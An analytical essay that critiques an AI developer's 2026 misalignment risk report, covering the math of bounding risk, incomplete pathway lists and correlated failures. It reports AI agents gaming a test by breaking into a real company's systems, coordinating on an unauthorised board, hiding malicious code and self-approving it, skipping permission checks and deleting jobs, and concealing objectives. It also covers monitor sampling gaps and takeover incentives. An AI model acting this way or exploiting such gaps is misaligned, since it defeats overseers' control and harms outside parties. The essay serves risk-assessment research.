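Two people could agree on every verbal rating and still assign maximum probabilities that differ by a factor of a hundred. If seven of the ratings mean 0.01% and one means 1%, the total is 1.07%. Nearly all of that total comes from one pathway, which the wording of the ratings does not distinguish from the others.

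METR agreed that if each of the eight pathways contributes little risk, the overall risk is low. But for eight equal maxima to add up to no more than 1%, each must be at most 0.125%. An assessor who considers 1% low both for each pathway and for the total could end up with a total eight times too high.

### What would turn a judgement into a maximum

The simplest improvement would be for developers to state a numerical limit for each pathway, the event and period it covers, and their confidence in it. Reviewers could then work out how much evidence each limit needs. A developer would need about 2,400 independent, realistic trials without a failure to show by trials alone, at 95% confidence, that a pathway's probability is at most 0.125%. If it could separately defend a 10% limit on whether the model would try, it would need only about 240 such trials of the rest of the pathway. Its confidence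 in the whole list would still be lower than 95%, because with eight limits each held at 95% confidence, the chance of at least one mistake could be as high as 40%.

Numbers can be as arbitrary as words, so the people who set them also need a track record. In 2025 METR recommended that Anthropic make more predictions about its models' performance. In March it complained that the company had made few testable predictions about which long tasks Opus 4.6 could complete. It also pointed out that Anthropic had never said how much misbehaviour, or what kind, would count as evidence of dangerous goals. Without such a statement, staff can explain away each new example.

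Researchers can score experts' forecasts of smaller events on a pathway, since nobody can score a forecast of human extinction. For self-exfiltration, a developer might predict how often its staff would stop a simulated theft of the weights before it finished. Suppose its experts name 100 separate events and give each a probability of at most 1%. If five of them happen, the experts' maxima are almost certainly too low, since if the maxima were right and the events were independent, five or more would happen at most about 0.3% of the time. Good results would give some reason to trust the experts on similar questions, but could not confirm a maximum of 0.01% for something that has never happened.

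Outside reviewers can check the inputs as far as their access allows, as METR did when it asked about training pressure in 2025. Jurkovic and colleagues based their October 2026 review of the misalignment section only on Anthropic's internal report, and they call their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, although it made no redactions.

METR had far more access for its assessment of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. In the accompanying review, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from automated research was low for the models of July, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. The public cannot check most of the reasoning because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found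 most informative, to avoid speeding up other developers.

Even when the published evidence is redacted, reviewers could still check the maxima by reading the confidential evidence, writing down their own maximum for each pathway before seeing the developer's, and publishing both sets of figures. If the developer's maximum for self-exfiltration is 0.01% and the reviewers' is 1%, the public will know that the evidence does not yet support the lower figure, even if neither side can disclose why.

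## Whether the list of pathways is complete

Even if the upper bounds on risk from the eight listed pathways are correct, they do not limit the risk of a catastrophe that happens by a pathway not on the list. Anthropic argues that this remaining risk is low because its threat modelling is sufficient (Claim 7).

### Claim 7

Anthropic spends about two of the August report's 186 pages on the claim that its list is complete. Its main argument is that a careful search produced these eight pathways and would probably have found any much worse one. The list has also changed little since the pilot, but this is weak evidence because Anthropic revises the list itself. In the pilot, Anthropic called its pathways the "most salient" ones, and a salient pathway is one that comes to mind easily.

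A better argument for Claim 7 is that many of Anthropic's defences don't depend on the list. According to thezvi, the monitors that review the models' internal work check for anything that contributes to one of the eight pathways, and also for deception, deliberate sabotage, weakened security and attempts to avoid observation. Blackmailing an employee isn't on the list, but a model planning it would probably have to deceive somebody, and a monitor might detect that. Evidence that a model has no inclination to do harm also counts against every pathway that starts with such an inclination, whether or not it is listed.

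These general defences also have gaps. The monitors check only steps in which a model uses a tool, for example to run a command or edit a file, so they could miss a model that does its damage by talking an employee into something. thezvi thinks monitors should never leave an area completely unwatched and should flag anything they can't make sense of. Flagging such cases is a good idea, because an unlisted pathway may at first look odd. But it would produce many more alerts, and Anthropic's researchers read only about 50 cases a week by hand.

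thezvi's main objection is that the eight pathways are not a fair sample of what could go wrong. When researchers train an AI model, they keep back some examples as a "held-out test set", because a good score on examples the model has already seen says little about how it will do on new ones. Anthropic's staff knew the eight pathways when they designed their defences and wrote their arguments. thezvi would give the eight much more weight if the staff had not prepared for them specifically. A student who sees eight exam questions in advance and answers them all well may know the whole subject, or may know only those eight answers.

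He is right that success against the eight listed pathways is little evidence of success against a ninth. His objection is weaker against evidence that people gathered without the list in mind, such as tests of whether a model behaves well in general. But that evidence helps only if it applies to the ninth pathway, which is the point in dispute.

thezvi also finds a pattern in Anthropic's reasoning. The company takes the clearest form of a danger, shows that this form is unlikely, and concludes that the danger is unlikely. For example, the clearest form of escape is a model copying its weights to an outside computer. Even if Anthropic can rule that out, a model could still do harm on outside computers while its weights stay where they are.

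The August report's section on its own limitations has four headings, which cover hidden abilities, sudden changes as models grow, awareness of being tested, and misalignment that appears only in rare conditions. None of them is about a missing pathway. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a commentary on the company's first risk report, proposes a section called "Risks Not Considered", in which Anthropic would explain each omission, including any risk that another major developer lists. This would take little work, but it would help only with risks that somebody has already described.

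### The car that won't start

People who look at an incomplete list tend not to notice how much is missing. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) showed this in *Fault Trees* with a fault tree for a car that fails to start. The full tree had seven branches: the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition, other engine problems, mischief such as vandalism, and "all other problems". Participants estimated how many of 100 hypothetical failures belonged to each branch.

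Other participants saw a tree with three branches removed. The causes on those branches were still possible, so participants should have moved all of those cases to "all other problems". The table compares what they put there with what they should have put, judging by the answers of the group that saw the full tree.

| Participants | Branches removed | "All other problems", full tree | Same, shortened tree | What it should have been |
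|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 7.8% | 14.0% | 46.8% |
| Ordinary people | Battery, fuel system, engine | 7.8% | 22.7% | 61.1% |
| Experienced mechanics | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 6.0% | 21.5% | 44.1% |

In the first row, the missing branches accounted for 39 percentage points, and people moved only 6.2 of them, or about 16%. In the second row, they moved 28%. The mechanics did better but still moved only 41%, even though the missing causes included something as ordinary as the ignition.

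Fischhoff and colleagues also found that adding detail to the tree had only small effects on people's judgements. A detailed discussion of eight pathways may therefore do little to remind readers of a ninth. Presenting one branch as two did make it seem more important, which fits later work on support theory.

Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three of the reasons psychologists have proposed for why people neglect "all other problems". People may not think of causes that they can't see on the page (availability). They may be unsure which branch a cause belongs to (ambiguity). Or they may trust whoever drew the tree to have included everything important (credibility). The remedy depends on the reason. A warning that the tree is incomplete would help people who trust it too much, but people who can't think of other causes need someone to suggest some.

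The percentages don't apply directly to AI developers, because these participants were dividing up a fixed total of 100 cases, whereas a developer sets its residual without knowing the total. As a rough guide, if a developer judges its residual to be at most 0.5%, that limit should be about 1% if the developer underestimates by the same proportion as the mechanics, and about 1.7% if it underestimates by the proportion in the first row. The mechanics also had an advantage that AI developers lack, because they had seen many cars fail.

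### What the nuclear industry left out

The nuclear industry had this problem even with a far more thorough list. In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the Reactor Safety Study, led by Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. His team combined fault trees with event trees, which work forwards from a first failure to its possible consequences. They studied two American plants in detail and estimated that a reactor core would melt about once in 20,000 years of operation.

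Critics doubted that anyone could be so precise about accidents that had never happened, and the Commission asked a group under the physicist Harold Lewis to review the study. In 1978 the group reported that the methods were sound but that Rasmussen's team had greatly understated the uncertainty. The reviewers couldn't tell whether the estimate was too high or too low. They also accepted that nobody can prove a fault tree complete. An analyst can only try to show that whatever is missing adds little to the risk. In January 1979 the Commission announced that it no longer considered the study's overall risk figure reliable.

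Two months later, about half of a reactor's core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, although very little radiation escaped. A relief valve opened, as it should have, but then stuck open, so cooling water escaped. A light in the control room showed only that the valve had received the signal to close, and the operators took this to mean that it had closed. They also concluded from another instrument that the system held too much water, so they cut back the emergency cooling, which had started automatically and was working.

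By then, American reactors had run for about 400 years in total. At the estimated rate of one melted core per 20,000 years of operation, the chance of a meltdown in that time was about 2%. The accident made the estimate harder to believe, without refuting it.

Rasmussen's team had included stuck-open relief valves in its analysis and had warned that small leaks contributed more to the risk than the large pipe breaks that worried regulators most. It had paid much less attention to operators who misunderstand what is happening and switch off a working safety system. A list can therefore include the event that starts an accident but omit the steps that lead from it to disaster. Likewise, an assessor who lists "self-exfiltration" as a pathway for AI may not have considered that staff could see the alarm and blame a faulty monitor.

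The industry had a record of the missing route before the accident, but its trees did not include it. In 1977 the same kind of valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators there also cut back the emergency cooling. The reactor was running at low power, somebody noticed the valve in time, and the core was undamaged. The operators at Three Mile Island never received a clear account of the incident.

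### The attack on Hugging Face

Two events of 2026 allow a similar check on the AI lists. The first was an attack on 11–13 July, when agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face's real systems. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack. According to METR, their main aim seems to have been to understand how the test was scored. *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* (Kumari, 2026) similarly reports that the models had become focused on solving the test.

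Five of Anthropic's eight pathways bear some resemblance to this.

| Pathway | What matches | What doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted undermining of safety research | Agents that know how a test is scored can spoil its result | They seem to have wanted to do well in the test, not to damage research |
| Poisoned training data | thezvi says the events around the attack corrupted OpenAI's training process | The corruption was incidental, with no plan to shape a later model |
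| Self-exfiltration | The agents reached systems outside their test | This pathway requires a model to copy its own weights and run elsewhere |
| Rogue internal deployment | They worked together without supervision | OpenAI had started the agents itself and knew they were running |
| Undermining other AI developers | They broke into a company that many AI developers rely on | They were not trying to set back its research |

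None of the five pathways clearly matches the attack. A supporter of the list could put it in the first row, and a critic could say that it fits nowhere. Anthropic could also reply that the list covers routes to catastrophe, and that this attack, though serious, was not one. That defence is reasonable, but it leaves open what would have happened if equally determined agents had broken into a hospital network or a power company to get what they wanted.

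thezvi thinks the attack exposes a flaw in how Anthropic frames the threat. As he reads it, the company is concerned with models that do harm on purpose, whereas most of the harm at OpenAI was a side effect of agents pursuing something else. He says many of the eight pathways seem to require a cartoon villain, although he adds that real villains have often behaved like one.

Anthropic's definition of misalignment is broader than this suggests. It surely covers breaking into a company to learn about a test, because that is illegal. By thezvi's own paraphrase, harm counts whether or not the model intended it. So the definition covers incidental harm when a model uses means it should have known were wrong, but not honest mistakes. thezvi passes on an example from Nate Soares in which an aligned AI carelessly starts a group of other agents that turn out to be misaligned.

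Suppose an agent deletes records that a safety team needs. The loss is the same in all three cases below, but they enter Anthropic's sum differently.

| Why the agent deletes the records | Where the harm goes in the August sum |
|---|---|
| It wants the safety research to fail | Covered risk, under targeted undermining |
| It needs the disk space to finish its task, and ignores a rule against deleting them | Covered or uncovered risk, depending on how the assessor reads the pathway |
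| It mistakes them for temporary files | Nowhere |

The third case was in scope in February, when Anthropic defined sabotage to include a model "inadvertently" altering the results of safety research and named innocent mistakes in high-stakes situations as one possible cause. The later report leaves out this source of harm. A narrower scope can make an argument clearer, but the difference matters when comparing the two reports.

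Defining pathways by their effects would help. "Safety research gives the wrong answer because of something a model did" covers all three rows, and people investigating an incident could apply it without first determining the model's goals. But this pathway would be harder to assess because it includes ordinary bugs, and models now write much of the code.

### The unfiltered feedback platforms

The second event concerns a different threat, the use of AI to make biological weapons. It isn't direct evidence about the eight pathways, but it shows how well the same company can list the places where a risk might arise.

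Anthropic uses classifiers, automated filters meant to block its models from helping anyone make a bioweapon. From May 2025 to April 2026, these filters did not run on its human-feedback platforms, where contractors talk to models and rate their answers. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), about 50,000 people had access and produced about 133 million exchanges. A setting intended only for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging, so nobody reviewed the exchanges.

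Anthropic published its February risk report while this gap was open. The report listed manual vetting of users exempt from the filters as a safeguard, but outside vendors had vetted these contractors, and many vendors could not have screened out someone seeking a known chemical or biological weapon. Anthropic later admitted that the report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". It now rates the risk at that time as low, rather than the "very low" it originally reported.

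After finding the gap, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 read everything the contractors had written, and the model flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to get harmful answers. Staff read the remaining 62, plus 30 randomly chosen red-teaming conversations, and found no clear misuse.

This is fairly reassuring about most of the contractors. It is less reassuring about red-teamers, because Anthropic thinks an attacker could probably have been hired for that job, where dangerous questions would look normal. Finding no misuse in 30 conversations only rules out a misuse rate above roughly one in ten, at 95% confidence.

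The Next Web also reports a second failure on the same platforms, in which a few contractors obtained a key that let them use models outside their assigned work. These included Mythos Preview, which they could use without the biological filters for about two weeks. Anthropic learned of this from an outside tip and contained it within 90 minutes.

Anthropic could easily have thought of the contractors, since it had hired the vendors and built the platforms, and any list of everyone who could talk to its models would have included them. If it overlooked 50,000 people with access to the models, it may have overlooked less visible things too. Anthropic concluded that other problems of this kind, still unknown to it, were now more likely. That conclusion was right, and it should also raise the allowance for unlisted routes in the misalignment sum.

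### Counting surprises

A developer can't list what nobody has thought of, but it can keep a record of how often its list turns out to be incomplete. Call an incident a surprise if it involves a serious failure that fits none of the listed pathways. If surprises arrive at random at a steady rate, the number in one year puts an upper limit on the rate:

| Surprises in one year | Highest yearly rate at 95% confidence |
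|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 |
| 1 | 4.7 |
| 2 | 6.3 |
| 3 | 7.8 |

The residual is then at most this rate multiplied by the chance that a surprise turns into a catastrophe. With two surprises and a chance of at most 1 in 1,000, that gives

6.3 × 0.1% = 0.63% a year

Even a year with no surprises would leave 0.3%.

The rate of surprises is easier to bound than the fraction that are catastrophic. If a developer has seen six surprises and none was catastrophic, that record alone shows only that fewer than about 39% of surprises are catastrophic. To defend a fraction of 1 in 1,000, the developer would have to argue from what its models can do and what they have access to, and those arguments will probably rest on the kinds of harm it already knows about.

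After Three Mile Island, American regulators began studying near misses for this reason. For each one, analysts estimated the probability of severe core damage, given what had already gone wrong. They added up these probabilities and divided the sum by the total number of years that reactors had run. In their first report, in 1982, they estimated 1.7 to 4.5 cases of severe core damage per 1,000 reactor-years for 1969 to 1979, at least thirty times Rasmussen's figure for a melted core. The industry's analysts thought this was far too high, but both sides were now arguing about events that had happened.

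An AI developer could do the same. If it had three surprises in a year and judged their chances of becoming a catastrophe to be 1 in 1,000, 1 in 5,000 and 1 in 10,000, the total would be 0.13%. This is an estimate. To get an upper bound, the developer would need to use the highest chance it could not rule out for each surprise, and add an allowance in case it had been lucky that year.

The count of surprises is only as reliable as the search for them. On 1 July 2026, Anthropic would have counted no break-ins during its tests of hacking ability, although at least two had already happened. Its first search then missed the fourth, which staff found only because they were assembling transcripts to share with METR. Anthropic also needs a rule for what counts as one surprise. All four break-ins came from the same partner's misconfigured tests, so they could count as four surprises or as one.

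### Comparing independent lists

Biologists estimate how many fish live in a lake by catching some, marking them, letting them go and catching a second batch. If most of the second batch have marks, the first catch must have included most of the fish. Two teams that draw up lists of pathways separately can make the same calculation:

estimated total = (number on list A × number on list B) / number on both

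Suppose one team lists 20 pathways and the other 15. If 12 are on both lists, the estimated total is 20 × 15 / 12 = 25. The teams have found 23 between them, so about 2 are missing. If only 6 are on both lists, the estimated total is 50 and the teams have found 29, so about 21 are missing.

The formula assumes that the teams work independently and that all pathways are equally easy to find. Neither is likely. People who work on AI safety read the same papers, so they will list the same familiar pathways and overlook the same obscure ones. Both problems usually increase the overlap between the lists and make the estimate too low. A small overlap is therefore strong evidence that many pathways are missing, but a large overlap is only weak evidence that few are. The formula also estimates the number of pathways rather than their risk, and one missing pathway could carry more risk than all the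 others together.

Anthropic's searches for break-ins show the difficulty. The first found three, and a later, much wider one found the same three and a fourth. The formula therefore estimates 3 × 4 / 3 = 4 incidents in total, which would mean none were missed. But staff already knew of the fourth incident when they ran the wider search, and both searches looked for signs that Claude had reached the internet, so neither would have found a different kind of misbehaviour.

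Teams from different professions would make the comparison more informative. Security engineers would probably list stolen passwords and badly configured servers, while political scientists might list gradual disempowerment, which none of Anthropic's eight pathways describes. The teams should also write their lists before they see the developer's. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's report, so they saw its eight pathways from the start. They expect different terms for future reviews, since Anthropic has announced greater access for independent evaluators. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, METR questioned the report's methods but affirmed that the risk is low. Two assessors can agree on a low rating because both overlooked the same thing, so METR's agreement can't replace a second list.

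### Predicting what the list will miss

After an incident, a team may be tempted to broaden the definition of a pathway to include it. To prevent this, each team could publish its list at the start of the year, with examples of what would and wouldn't count under each pathway, and predict how many of the year's serious incidents won't fit any pathway on the list. At the end of the year, people who don't know which team wrote which list would decide which pathway on each list, if any, each incident fits.

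Suppose a developer predicts that at most 10% of incidents will fall outside its list of pathways, and 6 out of 20 do. If the true rate were 10% and the incidents were independent, 6 or more would fall outside the list only about 1% of the time, so the developer should raise the residual it adds for unlisted pathways. The scoring also has to prevent a team from winning with a list so vague that it covers everything, such as "a model misuses its access". A list should get credit for an incident only if the team had also named a safeguard against the pathway involved and said how well it would work.

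The same approach can test thezvi's objection. An outside team writes 20 routes to catastrophe and keeps them secret while the developer builds its defences. Testers then simulate each route safely. If the defences stop all 20, and the 20 are a fair sample of the routes this team would come up with, the developer can say with 95% confidence that its defences would stop at least 86% of those routes. To claim at least 99% with the same confidence, it would need to stop about 300 routes without a failure.

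That limit applies to the share of routes that get through, and the developer would still need to know how likely a model is to take one. The outside team may also fail to think of the worst route. Each secret route can be used in only one test, because once the developer has seen it and fixed the problem, it joins the dangers the developer has already prepared for.

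## Whether the maxima can fail together

The union bound takes the maxima as given, so it offers no protection if they all rest on one false assumption. For example, a developer may work out every maximum assuming that its models can't hide what they are doing.

### What depends on Claim 1

Anthropic's sum relies on an assumption of this kind, Claim 1, which is that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. According to thezvi, the August report acknowledges that many of the other claims would fail if this one were false.

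| Claim | What would happen to it if models could hide well |
|---|---|
| 2. Known misalignment does little harm | Staff judge a model's aims partly from its written reasoning, which might leave out the real ones |
| 3. Unknown pervasive misalignment is very unlikely | Clean records for earlier models and a clean alignment assessment would show little |
| 4. Unknown context-dependent misalignment does little harm | The same, for behaviour that was already easy to miss |
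| 5 and 6. Safeguards prevent much of the harm | The monitors might not catch even one attempt out of many |
| 7. The threat modelling is sufficient | The search for pathways would stand, but the general monitoring that supports it would be weaker |
| 8. Engineered risk is low | Few people would want to plant a flaw, as before, but tests would be less likely to find one |

A clean test result is much weaker evidence against misalignment if Claim 1 is false. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of being misaligned, and a test would reveal misalignment 95% of the time. After a clean result, the chance of misalignment falls to about 0.6%. If the model can hide misalignment well enough that the test would reveal it only 10% of the time, a clean result lowers the chance only to about 9%.

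Anthropic has some direct evidence for the claim. Its monitoring system has a few simple weaknesses that would let a model switch it off. When staff asked Mythos 5, Model 2 and earlier models to guess the system's most important weaknesses, none mentioned these. This is mildly reassuring, though a model that knew of them and wanted to use them would have had a reason to keep quiet. thezvi adds that the company detects misalignment mainly through models' written reasoning, so the claim is less reassuring where nobody reads that reasoning, or where a model can tell that nobody does.

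Tests by the UK's AI Security Institute provide evidence on both sides. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a reading of the document for security specialists, describes 122 runs of one hacking challenge, for which the institute had removed the models' usual safeguards and given them internet access. In ten of those runs, the models took 19 actions against real targets, and Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 of them. In the most serious case, an agent hid a malicious program inside a genuine bug fix for someone else's software, then used a second account to approve the change. The agent had clearly tried to act covertly, but it had picked the wrong target, which fits Anthropic's view that models are still bad at this.

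### The chance that the argument is wrong

When a report puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion, that is really the probability if the report's argument is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, write the full probability as

P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A)

where X is the catastrophe, A means that the argument is sound, and the vertical bar means "given".

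In their example, the argument looks solid, with a one in a thousand chance of a serious flaw. If it has one, the chance of catastrophe is also one in a thousand. The second term is then 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁶, so the probability of catastrophe is about one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure.

One in a thousand is a low estimate of how often arguments are flawed. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of medical papers if every paper got the scrutiny that papers in top journals get, and many flawed papers are never retracted. They also point to a safety analysis for the Brookhaven collider, which used about 30 steps to put the risk from strangelets below two in a billion per year. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, more than a million times the stated risk. *Judicial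 Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) records that a physicist later spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ for a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider, a figure that no human argument is reliable enough to support by itself.

Ord and colleagues distinguish three places where an argument can fail:

- *Theory.* In the nineteenth century, Lord Kelvin calculated from the Earth's heat that it was 20 to 40 million years old. Nobody yet knew about radioactivity, which supplies extra heat.
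- *Model.* The designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954 understood the physics but left out the contribution of one form of lithium. The explosion was 15 megatons instead of the 4 to 8 they had predicted.
- *Calculation.* NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones.

An argument about AI can also fail in its theory, its model or its calculations. The theory might be that an AI's written reasoning mostly shows its plans. The model is the division into pathways and kinds of misalignment, and the calculations include practical work such as searching transcripts for break-ins.

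A critic could reply that the true risk might also be lower than the report says. Ord and colleagues agree that doubt about an argument can work in both directions, but when the stated risk is already close to zero, almost any other figure is higher. They also apply this reasoning to their own argument. Even if there were a 90% chance that they were wrong and the estimate of one in a billion should stand, the remaining 10% would raise the probability to about one in ten million.

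### The doubt in a sum and in a product

The same formula works when A is a single shared assumption. Take a developer that has defended a maximum of 0.05% for each of eight pathways, all on the assumption that its models can't hide their behaviour. The sum is 0.4%. The developer then puts the chance that this assumption is false at no more than 10%. In that case it can defend only 2% for each pathway, or 16% in total. The ceiling for the eight pathways becomes

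0.9 × 0.4% + 0.1 × 16% = 0.36% + 1.6% = 1.96%

or nearly five times the original figure. More than four-fifths of it comes from the case in which the assumption is false. Halving all eight original maxima would therefore lower the ceiling only to 1.78%, while halving the chance of a false assumption would lower it to 1.18%. If the developer could defend no maximum at all in the bad case, it would have to assume that a catastrophe was certain there, and the ceiling would be 10.36%.

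The ceiling would also be 1.96% if each pathway rested on a separate assumption with a 10% chance of being false. Each pathway would contribute 0.9 × 0.05% + 0.1 × 2% = 0.245%, and the eight would add up to 1.96%. The two cases differ in whether the errors occur together.

| | One shared assumption | Eight independent assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| All eight maxima hold | 90% | 43% |
| At least three fail | 10% | 4% |
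| All eight fail | 10% | 1 in 100 million |

If the maxima rest on independent assumptions, a developer will probably have one or two bad ones and may learn from discovering them. A shared assumption will probably leave no bad maxima to discover, but if it is false, the developer could not defend a ceiling below 16%, forty times the one it published.

Products are less forgiving. Consider a pathway whose maximum is the chance that misalignment is present multiplied by the share of the harm that gets past the safeguards. If models can't hide, these are at most 1% and 10%. If they can, they are 20% and 90%. An assessor who allows for the 10% doubt in each factor separately gets 2.9% and 18%, and multiplies them to get 0.52%. Calculating the two cases separately and then combining them gives

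0.9 × (1% × 10%) + 0.1 × (20% × 90%) = 1.89%

which is more than three times as high. The first method goes wrong because it treats hidden misalignment and failing safeguards as unrelated, when the same ability to hide causes both. Anthropic's formula multiplies these two factors, and Claim 1 supports the limits on both. The company could avoid the error by working out its whole sum twice, once with Claim 1 true and once with it false.

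### Safeguards with a common weakness

Safeguards can fail together even if the models hide nothing. On Anthropic's contractor platforms, one setting turned off both the bioweapon filters and the record of what they would have flagged. Two safeguards that each miss 10% of dangerous requests together let through 1% if they fail independently. If a common switch turns both off for 2% of those requests, about 3% get through.

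ai.rud.is draws attention to another incident in the August report. An employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a computer cluster with very sensitive resources. Anthropic did not log this employee's use of AI, and its automatic monitoring did not cover it. Old instructions led the agent to start further agents with their permission checks turned off, and one of these deleted a large number of computing jobs. People found out because the jobs were gone. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but it has no monitoring record that could confirm this. The same blind spot had removed the alarm and the evidence about motive. The company says new controls would very likely have stopped the agents from skipping the permission checks, though its monitoring still doesn't cover every employee.

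Misalignment could also spread from one copy of a model to others while they are in use. According to Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment*, this risk is likely to grow as developers give their models lasting memory and access to more of the company's work. Models are also getting better at finding ways around the security barriers that might contain it. Among company risk reports, only Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos had explicitly discussed this risk.

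The misalignment that Anthropic calls context-dependent is less worrying if it stays rare, but it might not stay rare if it can spread between sessions. If a trigger occurred in one session out of 100,000, and each affected session passed the misbehaviour on to two others, one case would become more than 100,000 after 17 rounds. Nobody has shown that misalignment spreads like this in practice. But a maximum based on how often it first appears depends on the assumption that it doesn't, and this assumption would affect several pathways.

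### Combined pathways

A model that only partly completes two pathways might still cause a catastrophe that neither would have caused alone. Two of Anthropic's pathways, code backdoors and poisoned training data, complement each other particularly well. Suppose one analyst finds little danger in backdoors because a later model would have to be misaligned to use one, and a second finds little danger in poisoned data because the company's security would contain a misaligned later model. Each analyst is right as long as the model fails on the other pathway. A model that did both would produce a misaligned successor and leave it a backdoor to escape through, and neither analyst would have counted that risk.

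In effect, the combination is an unlisted pathway. An assessor can add such combinations to the list, but eight pathways form 28 pairs and 56 groups of three. Even a maximum of 0.01% for each pair would add 0.28% to the total. The assessor also can't find these maxima by multiplying the maxima for single pathways, because a model able and inclined to plant a backdoor may well poison the data too. If each has at most a 2% chance, the maximum for both together is 2%, not 0.04%.

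It would be simpler to redefine each maximum as a limit on the chance that its pathway plays *any* part in a catastrophe, alone or with others. A catastrophe that combines several listed pathways then falls under at least one maximum, and the union bound covers it. The maxima will be higher, because the assessor of each pathway has to allow for partial success on the others.

Anthropic's main sum already allows for harm from a backdoor combined with poisoned data, since each term covers all eight pathways together. But anyone who used the company's separate discussion of single pathways to estimate the expected harm would have to add the harm from combinations.

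### When the model chooses the route

Terrorists look for weak points before they attack, whereas a pump is no more likely to fail because its backup is weak. Gerald Brown and Tony Cox concluded in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (2011) that probabilistic risk assessments are, in general, unjustified for terrorism. Attackers research their options and act on what they learn, which may differ from what the defenders know. Even unbiased, well-calibrated experts can therefore give probabilities that mislead the defenders.

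To see how, imagine a building with ten doors. The guard correctly believes that each door has a 10% chance of being unlocked, independently of the others. An intruder who picks a door at random gets in 10% of the time. An intruder who tries all the handles gets in if any door is unlocked, which happens

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%

of the time. The guard is right about every door but would be badly wrong to put the second intruder's chance at 10%.

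Anthropic monitors some kinds of internal traffic much more closely than others. According to ai.rud.is, its more thorough monitor reads a 25% sample of the potentially harmful actions that models take through common coding tools, but only 0.2% of other internal traffic that involves tools. If a model attempted sabotage 60 times, the monitor would almost certainly read at least one attempt in the first kind of traffic, but would have only about an 11% chance of doing so in the second. The break-ins during hacking tests all happened in traffic sampled at 0.2%. According to thezvi, Anthropic concedes that a sufficiently aware model could in principle predict some of the gaps in coverage.

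Past frequencies mislead in the same way. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of attempting sabotage. It would succeed 1% of the time by seven of the eight routes and 30% of the time by the eighth. If earlier attempts were spread evenly over the routes, they succeeded 4.6% of the time on average, which suggests a risk of 0.046%. A model that picks the weakest route has a 0.3% chance of success. The developer can still set a valid ceiling by using the full 1% for every route, instead of dividing it among them:

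1% × (7 × 1% + 30%) = 0.37%

This ceiling holds whichever route the model chooses, or if it tries several. Brown and Cox's objection therefore weakens a bounding argument less than it weakens an estimate. But each success rate has to be the rate for an attacker that knows that route's weak points.

### How the number of routes affects the incentive

The 1% chance of an attempt is a shared assumption, because it appears in every line of the sum. In Carlsmith's analysis, an AI system must be able to plan and must care about results far enough ahead for a takeover to be useful. It must also have an incentive, which depends on five things: how much it values what it could do with power, how good its best peaceful alternative is, how likely the attempt is to succeed, how bad failure would be, and how strongly it objects to what it would have to do to take over.

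A numerical example shows why the number of routes matters. Suppose a model values a successful takeover at 100, a failed one at −50 and its best peaceful alternative at 40. At first, its only route to takeover involves lying to staff. This route has an 80% chance of success, so its expected value is 80 − 10 = 70, but developers have trained the model to object to lying, which subtracts 35. That leaves 35, so the model prefers the peaceful alternative. Then a second route opens that involves no lying. It has only a 65% chance of success, but its expected value is 65 − 17.5 = 47.5, so the model now attempts a takeover even though the training against lying worked.

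Carlsmith thinks many classic arguments about AI risk assume that AI systems could take over easily and in a great many ways. Inhibitions about particular methods would then offer little protection, because the AI could use a method they don't cover. If only a few methods are available and each might fail, imperfect training can be enough protection, and so can making the peaceful alternative more attractive. He is describing rational planners, which current models may not be. Still, a developer that measures how often its model tries to escape and then gives it new permissions can't assume that the old figure applies.

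### How long limited planning helps

Current models probably can't compare every route and pick the one with the weakest defence, so it seems exaggerated to picture them as strategists. The agent that faked approval for its bug fix couldn't find the right target. In the four break-ins, Anthropic found no evidence that its models coordinated with other agents or tried to evade oversight, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Warns Its Own AI Could Undermine Safety Research*.

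But a group of agents can find a vulnerability without much planning if it tries enough possibilities. The roughly 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face shared what they learned on a message board, which must have kept many of them from repeating the others' failures.

The limits on planning are also receding. In October 2025, Anthropic could argue that Opus 4 was unreliable at complex tasks longer than tens of minutes. IBTimes UK reports that the break-ins involved sessions of roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. Long sessions don't prove good planning, but they show that models can now work on one task for more than a day. Anthropic has also given a warning that bears directly on Claim 1. In its stock-market filing of 26 October 2026, it warned that more capable models have become better at getting around oversight, including by concealing their objectives. The trend is also getting harder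 to measure. In a passage about Model 2 quoted by Axios, Anthropic says its most concrete tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities".

There may be little warning before the change. thezvi expects models to attempt a plan only if they think it might work and is worth the risk, or if they are too limited to see that it is a bad one. A model just clever enough to recognise a bad plan may therefore behave better than its predecessor, while a more capable one might find a good plan and act on it. People behave similarly when they get only one chance and failure would expose them.

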